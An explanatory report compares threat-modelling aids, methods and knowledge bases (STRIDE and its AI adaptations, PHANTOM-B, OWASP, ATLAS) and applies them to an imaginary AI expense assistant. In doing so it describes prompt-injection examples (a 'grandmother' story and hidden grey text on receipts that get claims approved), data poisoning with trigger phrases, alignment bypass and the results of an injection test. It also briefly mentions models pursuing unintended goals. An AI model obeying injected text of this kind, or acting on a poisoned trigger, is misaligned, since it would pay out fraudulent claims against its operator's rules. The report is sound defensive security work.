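# Threat elicitation aids, threat-modelling methods and threat knowledge bases for AI security

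## Three kinds of instrument for finding threats

Threat modelling means working out what can go wrong with a system through hostile action, and what to do about it. Software teams mostly do it with diagrams and discussion, preferably early, because a weakness costs less to remove from a design than from a finished product. Microsoft employees did much of the formative work on ordinary software between about 1999 and 2012. Teams now apply threat modelling to systems built around AI models, which can fail in ways that ordinary software does not.

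A team looking for threats might use a short list of prompts such as STRIDE, a staged procedure such as PASTA, or a catalogue of attacker behaviour such as MITRE ATLAS. Practitioners often call all of these "frameworks" or "methods", but they help in quite different ways, and a team that mistakes one for another can skip part of the job without noticing.

### Threat, vulnerability, attack and risk

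Suppose a company pays its employees' expense claims through a web portal that requires only a password to log in. The threat is that an outsider logs in as an employee and collects money on an invented claim. The vulnerability is the password-only login. An attack occurs when someone tries to guess a password and file the claim. Risk combines how likely an attack is with how much it would cost the company, so it can be low even when the vulnerability is obvious. For example, the outsider gains little if the portal pays only into bank accounts that the payroll office already has on file.

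The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathers definitions from NIST's own publications, and they mostly agree. Most describe a *threat* as a circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger, an *attack* is malicious activity against a system's resources or information, and *risk* is typically a function of the harm an event would do and its likelihood. However, one NIST report defines a threat as "the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event occurring", which would be part of risk under most of the other definitions. NIST warns that readers should not, in general, take the *Glossary*'s definitions as official or preferred.

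A threat on a team's list is also only a hypothesis. *Threat Modeling Generation Taxonomy*, by a practitioner who blogs as tmart234, describes the output of threat modelling as attack scenarios that nobody has yet checked against an implementation. The team lists the outsider with the guessed password whether or not the portal would let him in.

### The four questions

Many current accounts of threat modelling are organised around four questions. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, traces their wording to work between 2006 and 2014 and defends it phrase by phrase. This report uses the slightly altered version that he and fourteen other practitioners and academics put into the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*.

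A team answers "What are we working on?" with a shared picture of the system. In *How To Use This Book*, the opening pages of his textbook, Shostack used an earlier form, "What are you building?" He dropped "you" because it made the person asking sound like a visiting consultant. He avoids "building" because it invites a team to analyse the entire product, including finished parts that are expensive to change, rather than this month's work.

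The usual answer is a data flow diagram. *Knowledge is Power* (Wuyts, Sion and colleagues, 2019) names five types of element in these diagrams. External entities are the people and outside services that deal with the system. Processes compute, data stores hold information, and data flows connect the other parts. Trust boundaries matter most to a security team because they mark where data or control passes between parts of the system that the team trusts to different degrees. Shostack points out that data flow diagrams are older than threat modelling. A team can use a state machine or a sequence diagram instead.

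Threat elicitation is the step in which people identify the threats to a given system by asking "What can go wrong?" The question deliberately leaves out the word "threat" so that people without security training can join in and nobody spends the meeting arguing over what counts as one. Wuyts and colleagues describe two ways to do this with a diagram. The analyst can visit every element in turn, or every interaction (a sender, a flow and a receiver), and ask at each stop which types of threat apply. Either way, the analyst needs a technique for moving through the system and a repertoire of threat types to try. Without a written repertoire, the result depends heavily on who is in the room. Most of the instruments are meant to supply this repertoire.

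A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by reducing a risk, removing it, passing it to someone else or accepting it. In Shostack's example of removal, a sign-up process collects photographs of identity cards that the company never looks at again, so the team can stop collecting them.

The Manifesto's last question is "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack's own version omits "enough". He began with mechanical checks, such as whether there is a diagram and anybody filed tickets for the problems found, and later added softer ones, such as whether the participants would do it again. He accepts that "good enough" suits organisations that are just starting, but objects that it draws attention away from whether the work improves over the years.

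It is hard to say how widely teams use the four questions. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026) describes them as standard in industry and government, citing Anthropic, Google, MITRE and the US Food and Drug Administration as examples, but that is the estimate of Shostack, who invented them. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, sorts techniques by the same four questions in its Threat Modeling Project, which Shostack leads. NIST defines *threat modeling* quite differently, as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of a system or part of it. That definition doesn't conflict with the four questions, which are useful in practice for identifying which part of threat modelling any instrument covers.

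### What each kind supplies

An elicitation aid is a short set of prompts or categories that helps a team think of threats but leaves the rest of the threat-modelling process to them. STRIDE, the oldest aid in wide use, has six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. According to Dummies' *security threat modeling*, such a mnemonic contains no threats and only reminds people of the basic categories. The word "spoofing" may help the team think of the outsider with the guessed password, but they still have to come up with that threat themselves and then find out whether the portal would stop him.

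Shostack stresses the same property in *PHANTOM-B* (2026), which lists eight threats to systems that use language models. He wants readers to treat them as "prompts, rather than categories". A prompt helps a team move from a general worry to a particular threat, and it does not matter if that threat fits none of the headings, or two of them.

A multi-stage method is a prescribed sequence of steps, each with inputs and outputs, that ends in ranked threats or chosen defences. It therefore covers several of the questions. PASTA has seven stages. In the first, the team sets out what the business wants from the system; in the third, it draws the data flow diagram; and in the last, it assesses the damage and selects countermeasures. MAESTRO is a newer method for AI agents. A multi-stage method gives the team an order of work and a definite end point, but it takes time.

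A knowledge base is a maintained catalogue of attacker behaviour, with named entries and evidence for them. The best known are ATT&CK and ATLAS, which covers AI systems. Both come from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Neither includes guidance on when a team should use it or which entries apply to the team's own system. A knowledge base provides a record that somebody has already carried out a given attack, which a team cannot establish through discussion alone. An analytical taxonomy is a similar instrument that classifies possible attacks or risks, which its compilers derive from research literature or from reasoning. People consult the two in much the same way, but an entry in a taxonomy may describe something that no attacker has yet tried.

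The three kinds of instrument differ in function, and one can be used inside another. *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Frye and Woody, 2018), a paper from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed PASTA as the overall framework for analysing systems such as railways and power plants, and placed STRIDE's threat-finding step inside PASTA's fourth stage. Shostack's textbook compares the methods for each step to Lego blocks. *Threat Modeling Building Blocks*, from Shostack + Associates, points out that a team that knows which block did which job can replace the one that failed. Without that knowledge, the team might give up on threat modelling or retrain everybody in a new method.

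### Why the labels disagree

Published sources do not apply these distinctions consistently. Shostack's textbook, in its chapter *STRIDE*, calls STRIDE a "framework and mnemonic". *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper from the Software Engineering Institute, calls it the most mature threat modelling method and, a paragraph later, also a mnemonic. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine calls it one of the most successful methodologies. Wuyts and colleagues classify it as a threat knowledge base, alongside CAPEC, a catalogue of attack patterns, and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses.

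Much of this comes from people using one name for different things. Wuyts and colleagues assess STRIDE together with Microsoft's software tool and a published set of threat trees, which record the most common attack paths for each pairing of a STRIDE category with a type of diagram element. The trees are a stock of knowledge, so "knowledge base" is a fair description, though in a looser sense than the one above because it doesn't require evidence of real attacks. Shevchenko and colleagues describe a procedure in which the team first draws the diagram and then looks for threats across it, so they have reason to call it a "method". Wuyts and colleagues note that other teams use only the category names, in an informal brainstorm. All these versions share the six categories, which is the best reason for classing STRIDE as an elicitation aid.

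tmart234 draws the line somewhere else again, between using STRIDE to generate threats and using it to sort threats that the team already has. For sorting, he groups STRIDE with ATT&CK, CAPEC, CWE and the scoring system CVSS as ways to characterise results. His point is a useful corrective, because it ties the label to what the team does with the instrument. A spreadsheet with a STRIDE column that somebody fills in afterwards has elicited nothing.

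The Software Engineering Institute's survey shows how loose labels can lead to misleading comparisons. It lists twelve "methods". One is Security Cards, a deck of 42 cards that the survey describes as a brainstorming technique rather than a formal method. Another is CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores the severity of a known vulnerability. In the follow-up paper two months later, Shevchenko and colleagues acknowledged that CVSS is a scoring method while almost all the others detect threats, but they still rated it in the same tables. CVSS got a "yes" for consistent results and STRIDE got a "no". This comparison means very little, because scoring a known flaw consistently is a different job from discovering it.

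Shostack also uses these terms loosely, calling his own PHANTOM-B a tool, a framework, a mnemonic and a process in a single white paper. But *Why PHANTOM-B?* (2026) draws one of the sharper distinctions in this literature, between a threat elicitation tool and a static list of flaws such as the OWASP Top 10 for language models. He argues that the list describes what goes wrong with language models generally, while an elicitation tool makes the team ask what can go wrong in the system at hand. Wuyts and colleagues had earlier taken a similar view of OWASP's 2017 list for web applications, which they considered a flat statement of good practice, not intended for analysts to work through step by step.

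The argument is weaker than it looks. A team can turn any entry in a list into a question about its own system by asking "could that happen here?", and PHANTOM-B's prompts are also general headings until someone asks the same question of them. Shostack also sells training in his approach. The lists and the prompts seem to differ in length, wording and how easily people remember them in a meeting. These are differences of degree, so the OWASP lists belong with the elicitation aids too.

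The Infosecurity Magazine article uses a neater scheme that gives each of the four questions its own instruments: MAESTRO for what the team is working on, ATLAS and the OWASP lists for what can go wrong, a catalogue of defences called AIDEFEND for what to do about it, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for whether the team did a good enough job. The scheme works as a guide for newcomers, but it understates what MAESTRO does, since the article itself says that MAESTRO also assesses the system's risk.

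The activity has no settled name. Shostack's chapter on STRIDE lists five: finding threats, threat enumeration, threat analysis, threat elicitation and threat discovery. He thinks none is clearly best, but that they imply different views of where threats exist. "Finding" fits if threats exist in the software or the diagram, while "analysis" or "elicitation" fits better if they exist in the minds of the people doing the work. In that second case, a group can bring out only the threats its members can imagine, so the quality of the prompts matters a great deal.

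### Language models, agents and two ways to attack them

A language model is a program that continues text. It learns from a very large body of writing which fragments of text, or tokens, are likely to follow others, and it produces an answer one token at a time. The model receives all its input for a call as a single sequence of tokens, which contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's message and any accompanying documents.

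An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to take actions such as sending payments or running code. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes such systems as able to plan and take autonomous actions that affect the real world. The more tools an agent has, the more damage it could do. Shostack observes that an agent with login credentials can do whatever those credentials allow.

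Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The name echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into a chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in a web page, image or document for a model to read. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* (2025) describes an email that instructs the model reading it to send malicious emails to everyone in the user's contact list. Keeping commands and data apart reliably prevents SQL injection, but language models do not separate the two, which is why Shostack calls prompt injection currently unsolvable. The Infosecurity Magazine article is slightly more cautious and describes a complete fix as unlikely.

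Data poisoning is corrupting a model's training data to change how the model behaves. For example, an attacker might teach a model to respond in a particular way whenever a certain phrase appears. Shostack, relying on a 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues, says poisoning takes only about 250 documents across a very wide range of model sizes. A company that only uses somebody else's model cannot change its training data, but it can consider the risk of poisoning when choosing a model.

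CAISI's announcement also includes risks from models that take harmful actions with no attacker involved, for instance by pursuing a goal their makers did not intend. These risks fit poorly into threat modelling, which was developed to deal with hostile people.

### The expense assistant

This section compares the instruments on the same small imaginary system, an expense assistant that replaces the clerk behind the portal described earlier. A claimant uploads a receipt through a web page. An agent program passes the receipt and the company's spending rules to a language model to check whether the claim is in order. The program then either approves the claim, which releases the money, or flags it for review.

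In a data flow diagram, the claimant is the only external entity. The four processes are the web front end, the agent program, the hosted language model and the payment service. Two data stores hold the policy documents and the audit log. Six data flows connect these parts.

| Flow | What it carries | Crosses a trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant and web front end | Login, claim form and receipt; the decision comes back | Yes |
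| Web front end and agent program | The claim and the receipt | No |
| Agent program and hosted language model | Instructions, spending rules and receipt text; a recommendation comes back | Yes |
| Agent program and policy documents | Spending rules | No |
| Agent program and payment service | Orders to pay | Yes |
| Agent program and audit log | A record of each claim and decision | No |

The front end has a boundary because anyone with a login can upload anything. The boundary at the payment service separates a program that interprets documents from one that moves money. The language model has a boundary because another company runs it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes between organisations that train a model, those that operate one they have downloaded, and those that call one over the internet. The expense assistant calls its model over the internet,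 so every claim it processes discloses something to the provider. Under the definitions of Wuyts and colleagues, a model run by a third party would strictly be an external entity. Drawing it as a process keeps the team from treating its behaviour as someone else's responsibility.

Shostack's white paper includes an injection written for such a system. The expense claim comes with a fond story about a grandmother who found it better to approve the occasional out-of-policy expense, and keep her employees loyal, than to argue or tell management. He writes that if the model is the only control, a stay at the Ritz would be approved. On the diagram, the story passes from the claimant to the front end to the agent program as ordinary claim data, then enters the model along the same arrow as the company's instructions. The diagram shows no trust boundary between the story and the instructions, because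 a data flow diagram cannot show one inside a single message.

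## STRIDE and its adaptations for machine learning

STRIDE is the oldest method a team could apply to this diagram, and its inventors did not design it with anything like a language model in mind. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) described it in *The Threats To Our Products*, a memo for the teams behind Windows NT, Office and other Microsoft products. They wanted each team to look for six kinds of threat during design, before anyone searched the finished code for weaknesses. The memo appeared in an internal Microsoft journal, and Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE* that outsiders could not read it for more than a decade.

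### Six categories and six properties

Each category is the loss of one property that a secure system should have.

| Category | Property it violates | Example in the expense assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An outsider files a claim as an employee |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes the amount on a claim after the employee has filed it |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee denies having filed a claim, and nobody can prove otherwise |
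| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An employee reads a colleague's receipts |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of uploads stops the assistant from handling claims |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A claimant gains the power to approve claims |

*Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and two other Microsoft employees, uses this pairing to choose defences. For example, a team that has found an information disclosure threat needs a defence that keeps data confidential, such as encryption.

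STRIDE's categories are broader than their names suggest. *stride chart* (Shostack, 2007) gives pretending to be Bill Gates, microsoft.com or a Windows system file as examples of spoofing. Kohnfelder and Garg counted wasting printer paper as denial of service.

The STRIDE categories also overlap. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a textbook chapter co-written by the person who put the acronym together, gives the example of an attacker who gains an administrator's powers by posing as one, which is both spoofing and elevation of privilege. A team that spots and fixes either threat will often have dealt with both. The chapter sets repudiation apart from the other categories because denying an action is not itself an attack on the system.

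### STRIDE-per-element

Microsoft's teams had the STRIDE categories for some years before they had a good procedure for using them. According to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?*, teams would hold a big meeting, look at each piece of the diagram and ask what the spoofing or tampering threat to it was, with haphazard results. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* traces the remedy to an unpublished analysis by his colleagues Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, who reviewed known security flaws from a public catalogue and from Microsoft's response centre. The threats that concerned Microsoft clustered by type of diagram element, so the company charted the clusters and called the new procedure STRIDE-per-element.

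The team starts by drawing the diagram. For each element, it looks up the element's type in the chart, considers each threat category marked there, and lists any plausible threats. After covering every element, the team chooses a response to each threat. Finally, it checks that the diagram still matches the code and that every threat has a response.

| Element type | S | T | R | I | D | E | In the expense assistant | Prompts |
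|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Yes | | Yes | | | | 1 | 2 |
| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 24 |
| Data store | | Yes | Logs only | Yes | Yes | | 2, one of them a log | 7 |
| Data flow | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | | 6 | 18 |

Microsoft explains the gaps. An external entity may be a person, who can deny having done something or be impersonated, but the other four categories make little sense for a person. A data store has no entry for elevation of privilege because it only holds data and has no privileges of its own. Repudiation matters for logs because an attacker might flood a log with entries to hide what they did.

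The expense assistant therefore gets 51 prompts. It would get 50 under the 2006 chart, which has no repudiation entry for data stores, and 52 under Microsoft's 2007 list, which has one for every store. The way the team draws the diagram affects the count more. Hernan and colleagues draw each data flow as a one-way arrow, and two of the assistant's flows carry a reply, so drawing the replies as separate arrows would add six prompts. The assistant's diagram is small, with 13 elements. Shostack puts a typical Microsoft diagram at between 10 and 150.

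A prompt is not yet a threat worth acting on. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* derives at least 18 threats from a tiny diagram and concedes that many or most of them are not meaningful. Deciding which ones matter is the real work. For the expense assistant, a team might keep these:

- **Spoofing the web front end.** An attacker puts up a copy of the claims page and collects the passwords of employees who log in to it.
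- **Tampering with the flow to the payment service.** Someone with access to the company's network changes the account number in an order to pay.
- **Repudiation through the audit log.** An employee files trivial claims until the log overwrites the record of a fraudulent one, then denies having filed it.
- **Information disclosure on the flow to the language model.** Receipts from pharmacies and clinics reach the model's provider, whose staff could learn about employees' health.
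- **Denial of service against the language model.** A claimant uploads thousands of very long receipts on the last day of the quarter and uses up the company's allowance with the provider.

An engineer could come up with all five without knowing how a language model works.

Hernan and colleagues also have rules for checking the diagram itself. One is that every data store should have a writer and a reader. The expense assistant's diagram breaks this rule because it shows nobody writing the spending rules or reading the audit log. Leaving out the writer hides a threat, since whoever maintains the spending rules could raise the hotel limit just before a trip.

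For more detail, a team can turn the attacks at the ends of the published threat trees' branches into questions. Hernan and colleagues tried this on an imaginary system that collects sales figures. Their first question about tampering with a data flow was whether anything prevented an old message from being sent again. This led them to notice that a salesman could submit the same figures twice to win a trip to Hawaii, which they had missed until then. Asking the same question about the assistant raises the possibility that an employee could file one receipt twice.

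### STRIDE-per-interaction

Hernan and colleagues admit a weakness in analysing a system element by element. Nobody can show that parts which are each safe from spoofing remain safe once joined, and many threats appear only after the parts are joined. STRIDE-per-interaction addresses this by applying the six categories to each combination of sender, flow and receiver. Stellar's *STRIDE template*, a form for developers who build on the Stellar payment network, organises its questions this way.

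The expense assistant has six interactions, so a team that asks about all six STRIDE categories for each one has 36 questions. The team can shorten the list by following draft guidelines from UC Davis, under which developers look for threats at each trust boundary. Only the interactions with the claimant, the language model and the payment service cross one.

For the exchange between the agent program and the language model, the team asks under spoofing whether the recommendation really came from the provider, and under tampering whether anyone could have changed it on the way back. These questions are more concrete than "spoofing, process 3". However, the sender in this interaction is the agent program, which the company trusts. The person who wrote the receipt is two steps further back, so a team that considers one interaction at a time can easily overlook him.

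### Where a prompt injection fits

The claimant's story about his grandmother is hard to classify for much the same reason. It enters on the data flow from the claimant to the web front end, for which the chart lists tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The closest of these seems to be tampering, which on a data flow usually means altering a message in transit. But the claimant wrote the story himself and nobody altered it, so encrypting the connection would only ensure that it arrived intact.

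All six categories apply to the agent program and the language model, and several fit an injection. The claimant may file claims but not approve them, so if his story gets a claim approved, he has elevated his privileges. Kohnfelder and Garg include in that category running untrusted data as code inside a trusted process, which is close to what happens when a model follows instructions in a receipt. Their description of tampering includes causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly, and a wrongly approved claim is a fair example of that too. An injection that poses as a message from the operator is also spoofing. Other injections might make the model reveal the spending rules, which is information disclosure, or flag every honest claim, which is denial of service.

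*Threat Trees* (2014), an appendix to Shostack's textbook, covers only first-order threats, because an attacker who fully controls a machine can do almost anything afterwards and the list would never end. If the same rule is used to choose between STRIDE categories, the grandmother story belongs under elevation of privilege, and the improper payment is a consequence.

The choice of STRIDE letter matters little in practice. Hernan and colleagues had the same problem classifying an attack that deletes a salesman from a list. They called it tampering, although it could as well be denial of service, and told readers not to get hung up on terminology. It matters much more whether the words "elevation of privilege" would make anyone think of a fond story in an expense claim. An engineer who knows that language models can obey the documents they read might think of it, but one who doesn't will probably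 think of stolen administrator passwords.

The chart gives such an engineer little help. It omits elevation of privilege for data stores and data flows on the assumption that data has no privileges. This is sensible for programs that keep data and commands separate, but not for a language model. If someone plants a sentence in the policy documents, the model may treat it as an instruction from the company, and the closest threat category in the chart is tampering.

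Kohnfelder and Garg described a similar problem, which they called privilege misuse, but they kept it outside the six categories. One of their examples was an administrator who edits a document from an untrusted source while logged in with full powers. They thought that software could not completely prevent this and that customers needed rules against it. The expense assistant's agent program does the equivalent with every claim, since it handles a document from an untrusted person while able to pay that person. The old advice carries over fairly well, and here it means that the part of the system that reads receipts should not be able to release money.

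### Three attempts to adapt it

*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) presents STRIDE-AI, a method that starts with an inventory of assets instead of a data flow diagram. The inventory covers everything people produce or use while collecting data and training, tuning, deploying and maintaining a model. It has six groups: data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts.

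The team then carries out a failure mode and effects analysis, a technique first used in military and aerospace engineering. For each asset, the team lists what it is supposed to do and what it depends on to do it. Next, the team works out how the asset could fail and what the effects would be. After that, it matches each failure to a STRIDE threat and the security property at stake.

This puts training data in the inventory even when it comes from another organisation. The expense assistant's diagram contains no training data, so a team using STRIDE-per-element could arrive at data poisoning only by considering tampering with the language model. Mauri and Damiani also supply questions for finding failures, including how an asset could "perform an unintended function". A receipt is supposed to be evidence of spending, but a team asked how it could do something else might well answer that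 it could give the model an instruction. That seems a more natural route to prompt injection than any of STRIDE's six categories, although Mauri and Damiani had classifiers and similar models in mind. But much of the inventory would be out of the company's reach because it belongs to the model's provider.

Mauri and Damiani illustrate the method with an application from TOREADOR, a European research project. A single example like this can show that the steps are workable, but not that they find more threats than ordinary STRIDE would.

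*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) presents a separate method with the same name as the earlier one, which it does not cite. The new method keeps the six letters of STRIDE but gives each a new meaning.

| Category | New meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A fake service offers free access to a well-known model and records what people type |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An attacker plants a trigger phrase in the training data |
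| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Without logs, nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries reconstruct patient data from a medical model |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Specially made inputs use up as much energy and time as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt makes the model ignore its safety training |

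These are useful additions to the old meanings, but a team that took the table literally and replaced the old meanings with them would no longer look for the altered account number in the payment order.

The team applies the new meanings in four steps. It maps how data travels through the system and marks the "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries", looks for threats at each one, draws attack trees, and chooses defences according to a risk score. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz never define the term, but such a boundary is presumably where a model's unpredictable output enters the rest of the system. If so, the expense assistant has one between the language model and the agent program, where its diagram already showed an ordinary boundary.

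The risk score is likelihood multiplied by impact (*R = L × I*), each rated from 1 to 5. An attack that needs considerable resources and has no public tools has a likelihood of 1, and one that a beginner can carry out with automated tools has a likelihood of 5. Scores of 20 or more are critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium, and 5 or less low. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give weight poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model itself, as an example of a likelihood of 1. Its score therefore cannot exceed 5, so it would rank as low even if the result were catastrophic. They acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement.

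Fixed scores can also mislead when the same attack appears in different systems. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, uses STRIDE more loosely and lets one risk belong to several categories. It also rescores each risk for the system being assessed. In one scenario, wasting a model's tokens scored higher than in the review's general list because the attacker no longer needed special privileges.

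To validate their method, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested a chatbot in a sandbox. The chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, a small language model, and answered questions about a fictional company's products. Its input included customer emails. Using the method, they identified indirect prompt injection as a likely threat. They then ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. After they stripped formatting from retrieved documents and put markers around the emails, the success rate fell to 15% and the risk score fell from 20 to 10.

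The test is better evidence about the two defences than about the method, because nobody analysed the same chatbot with ordinary STRIDE, and indirect prompt injection was already a well-known attack on systems that read email. The paper reports no test against attackers who knew about the markers. Each of the five types of attack had 30 trials, so the 85% success rate reported for one type would mean 25.5 successes, though the figure may be rounded.

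*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six categories and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, unsafe use of tools, and corruption of the agent's memory or reasoning. Unlike the other categories, A describes the kind of system attacked and the method. The grandmother story therefore belongs under both A and elevation of privilege, which describes what the attacker achieves. This overlap makes the classification untidy, but a team that reads "prompt injection" under A is much more likely to think of the story.

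ASTRIDE is also software that automates the analysis. Three models that can read images each examine a system diagram and list threats, and a fourth combines their lists. Bandara and colleagues trained the first three on part of a set of about 1,200 synthetic examples. Their evidence is training curves and sample outputs. One model found one threat in a diagram before training and three afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that the curves suggest overfitting, so the model may have learned its examples too closely to do as well on new diagrams. They still conclude that ASTRIDE significantly improves accuracy, but they do not report how many real threats it missed or how many false ones it raised. Its performance is therefore unknown, though a team can use the extra category without the software.

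### Can STRIDE cover attacks on AI?

All three adaptations start from the view that STRIDE, or conventional security practice generally, is not enough for AI. Bandara and colleagues write that traditional frameworks do not effectively capture prompt injection and similar attacks. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz argue that traditional methods suit deterministic systems, in which the same input always produces the same output, whereas AI systems are probabilistic. Mauri and Damiani point out that conventional software has no training data through which an attacker could target it.

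The argument for applying STRIDE's original categories to AI is that they describe effects, and new attacks still have familiar effects. Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on a system's resources. This definition does not depend on how the attacker causes the effect. Data poisoning is tampering because it changes data that the attacker has no right to change. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) also classifies poisoning as tampering. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz in effect support using the original categories, since they fitted all their AI threats into those six.

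This reply is mostly right, but STRIDE has no letter for some harms. The Wisconsin chapter mentions a medical device that malfunctions and injures a patient, and suggests, not very seriously, adding a D for "damage" or "danger". Language models widen this gap. Suppose a stranger gets a health chatbot to give a patient dangerous advice. The main harm is the patient's injury, but none of the six properties includes safety. A team could call the attack tampering, but that would describe the method and not the harm.

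The point about probability is also stronger than the reply suggests, but it applies to the last step of STRIDE-per-element, when the team checks that it has mitigated each threat. Whether a threat has been mitigated is a reasonable question for a password check, but it is much harder to answer for a chatbot that still obeys 15% of hostile prompts. STRIDE has no guidance on what rate would be acceptable.

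Even when a category covers an attack, it may not prompt users to think of that attack. *Emerging Challenges* reports a comparison of three threat-modelling methods on four processes that use generative AI. Prompt injection was missing from one method's results for all four processes, but appeared in all four for the other two methods, which cover attacks on AI more explicitly. All three methods gave limited support for identifying threats from agents' behaviour, and none of their results included the leaking of a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The threats a method names seem to strongly influence which threats its users record.

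Some analysts therefore take the structure from STRIDE and the AI attacks from other sources. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses this approach for a healthcare assistant built on a language model. The researchers applied STRIDE to every element of the system diagram, then drew on ATLAS, the OWASP list for language models and conventional infrastructure threats to build a catalogue of attacks, which they assigned to eight boundaries in the system. When Shostack turned to language models, he also left STRIDE's six categories unchanged and wrote PHANTOM-B as a separate list to use alongside them.

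## PHANTOM-B and the OWASP lists for language models

PHANTOM-B is much narrower than STRIDE. In the July 2026 white paper that introduced it, Shostack restricts it to the parts of a system that use a language model and expects teams to keep using STRIDE on the whole diagram. He compares it to a fixed-length camera lens, which does one job very well because it doesn't zoom. The OWASP lists for language models cover many of the same threats in more detail and include advice on defences.

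### The eight prompts

Each letter of PHANTOM-B stands for a threat, and a team asks one question per letter about each language model in its diagram. The expense assistant has one model, so the team answers eight questions, compared with 51 prompts under STRIDE-per-element.

| Prompt | Question, in short | A threat to the expense assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | How could someone inject a prompt? | A claimant adds instructions to a receipt in pale grey type, which the model reads and a human reviewer misses |
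| Hallucination | What if the model makes up more than we hope? | The model approves a claim under a spending rule that does not exist |
| Anthropomorphization | Are we treating the model as a person? | The engineers tell the model to be wary of large claims and trust it to be as careful as the clerk was |
| Non-explainability | When must we justify an output, and to whom? | An employee asks why the assistant keeps flagging her claims, and nobody can tell her |
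| Training issues | What if the training data is bad, by accident or on purpose? | Someone has poisoned the model to approve any document that contains a certain phrase |
| Over-reliance | What does the model decide and control? | The model's recommendation is the only check before the company pays |
| Missing security engineering | Did we do the rest of the security work? | The web page still requires only a password |
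| Biases | What biases does the model have, and can we accept them? | The model flags receipts in foreign languages more often, so employees in some offices wait longer for their money |

Anthropomorphization and over-reliance are easy to confuse. Anthropomorphization means treating the model as human, for instance by expecting it to feel guilty about a wrong payment. Over-reliance means accepting its output because checking it would take time or money. Shostack gives the example of a student who called a language model's diagram "pretty good" although the class had just discussed trust boundaries and the diagram had none.

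Under non-explainability, the company has to explain the decision, because a model asked for its reasons will produce a plausible story instead of an accurate account. Saving the model's stated reasons in the audit log therefore wouldn't answer the employee's question.

The white paper also suggests, in the form of a question, that an instruction such as "Do not do X" might make X more likely. A month later, Shostack + Friends Blog stated more firmly that such instructions tend to backfire. Neither cites a test, so a team should try its own instructions before relying on the claim.

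Five of the eight threats in the table need no attacker and could be classed as quality problems. Most still belong in threat modelling, which deals with hostile action, because an attacker can exploit them. For example, an employee who notices that the model invents generous rules can file claims likely to trigger this behaviour. Over-reliance also increases the damage from an injection, which is small if somebody checks the model's recommendations.

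The white paper has nine questions for its eight letters. The one without a letter is whether the team controls which data the model can access and where that data could end up. A team working from the eight words alone could easily miss it. For the expense assistant, this question would lead the team to the medical receipts that the assistant sends to the model's provider.

### What PHANTOM-B leaves out

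Shostack wrote PHANTOM-B for people who call a model, whether a provider hosts it or they download it and run it on their own hardware. He doesn't try to cover threats to those who train models. Callers can't change the training data, but they can test for bias. For example, the company could submit the same claim in several languages and compare the results.

PHANTOM-B also contains no defences. Shostack left them out because other sources cover them amply and because they change faster than the threats do. This keeps the list short, but an inexperienced team may not know how to address the threats it finds. After finding the grey instructions on the receipt, for example, the team might tell the model to ignore instructions on receipts. The team would then be trusting the model to behave like a conscientious clerk, which the third prompt warns against.

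Shostack's rule that the eight items are prompts and not categories saves some argument about where a threat belongs. Suppose the grey text makes the model invent a rule, and the company pays because nobody checks. The team could file this under prompt injection, hallucination or over-reliance, but it can write the threat down once without choosing between them. However, he also suggests asking "Do we have one or more of each threat?", which treats the prompts as categories. This is a reasonable way to look for gaps, provided nobody invents a weak threat to fill one.

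Some of the white paper's remarks about models are out of date. It calls them "shockingly bad at math", which was no longer true of the best models even when the paper appeared. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The hallucination prompt is still useful, because a model that can solve such problems may misread a crumpled receipt. But a team should test the model it uses instead of assuming that it is bad at math.

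### Shostack's comparison table

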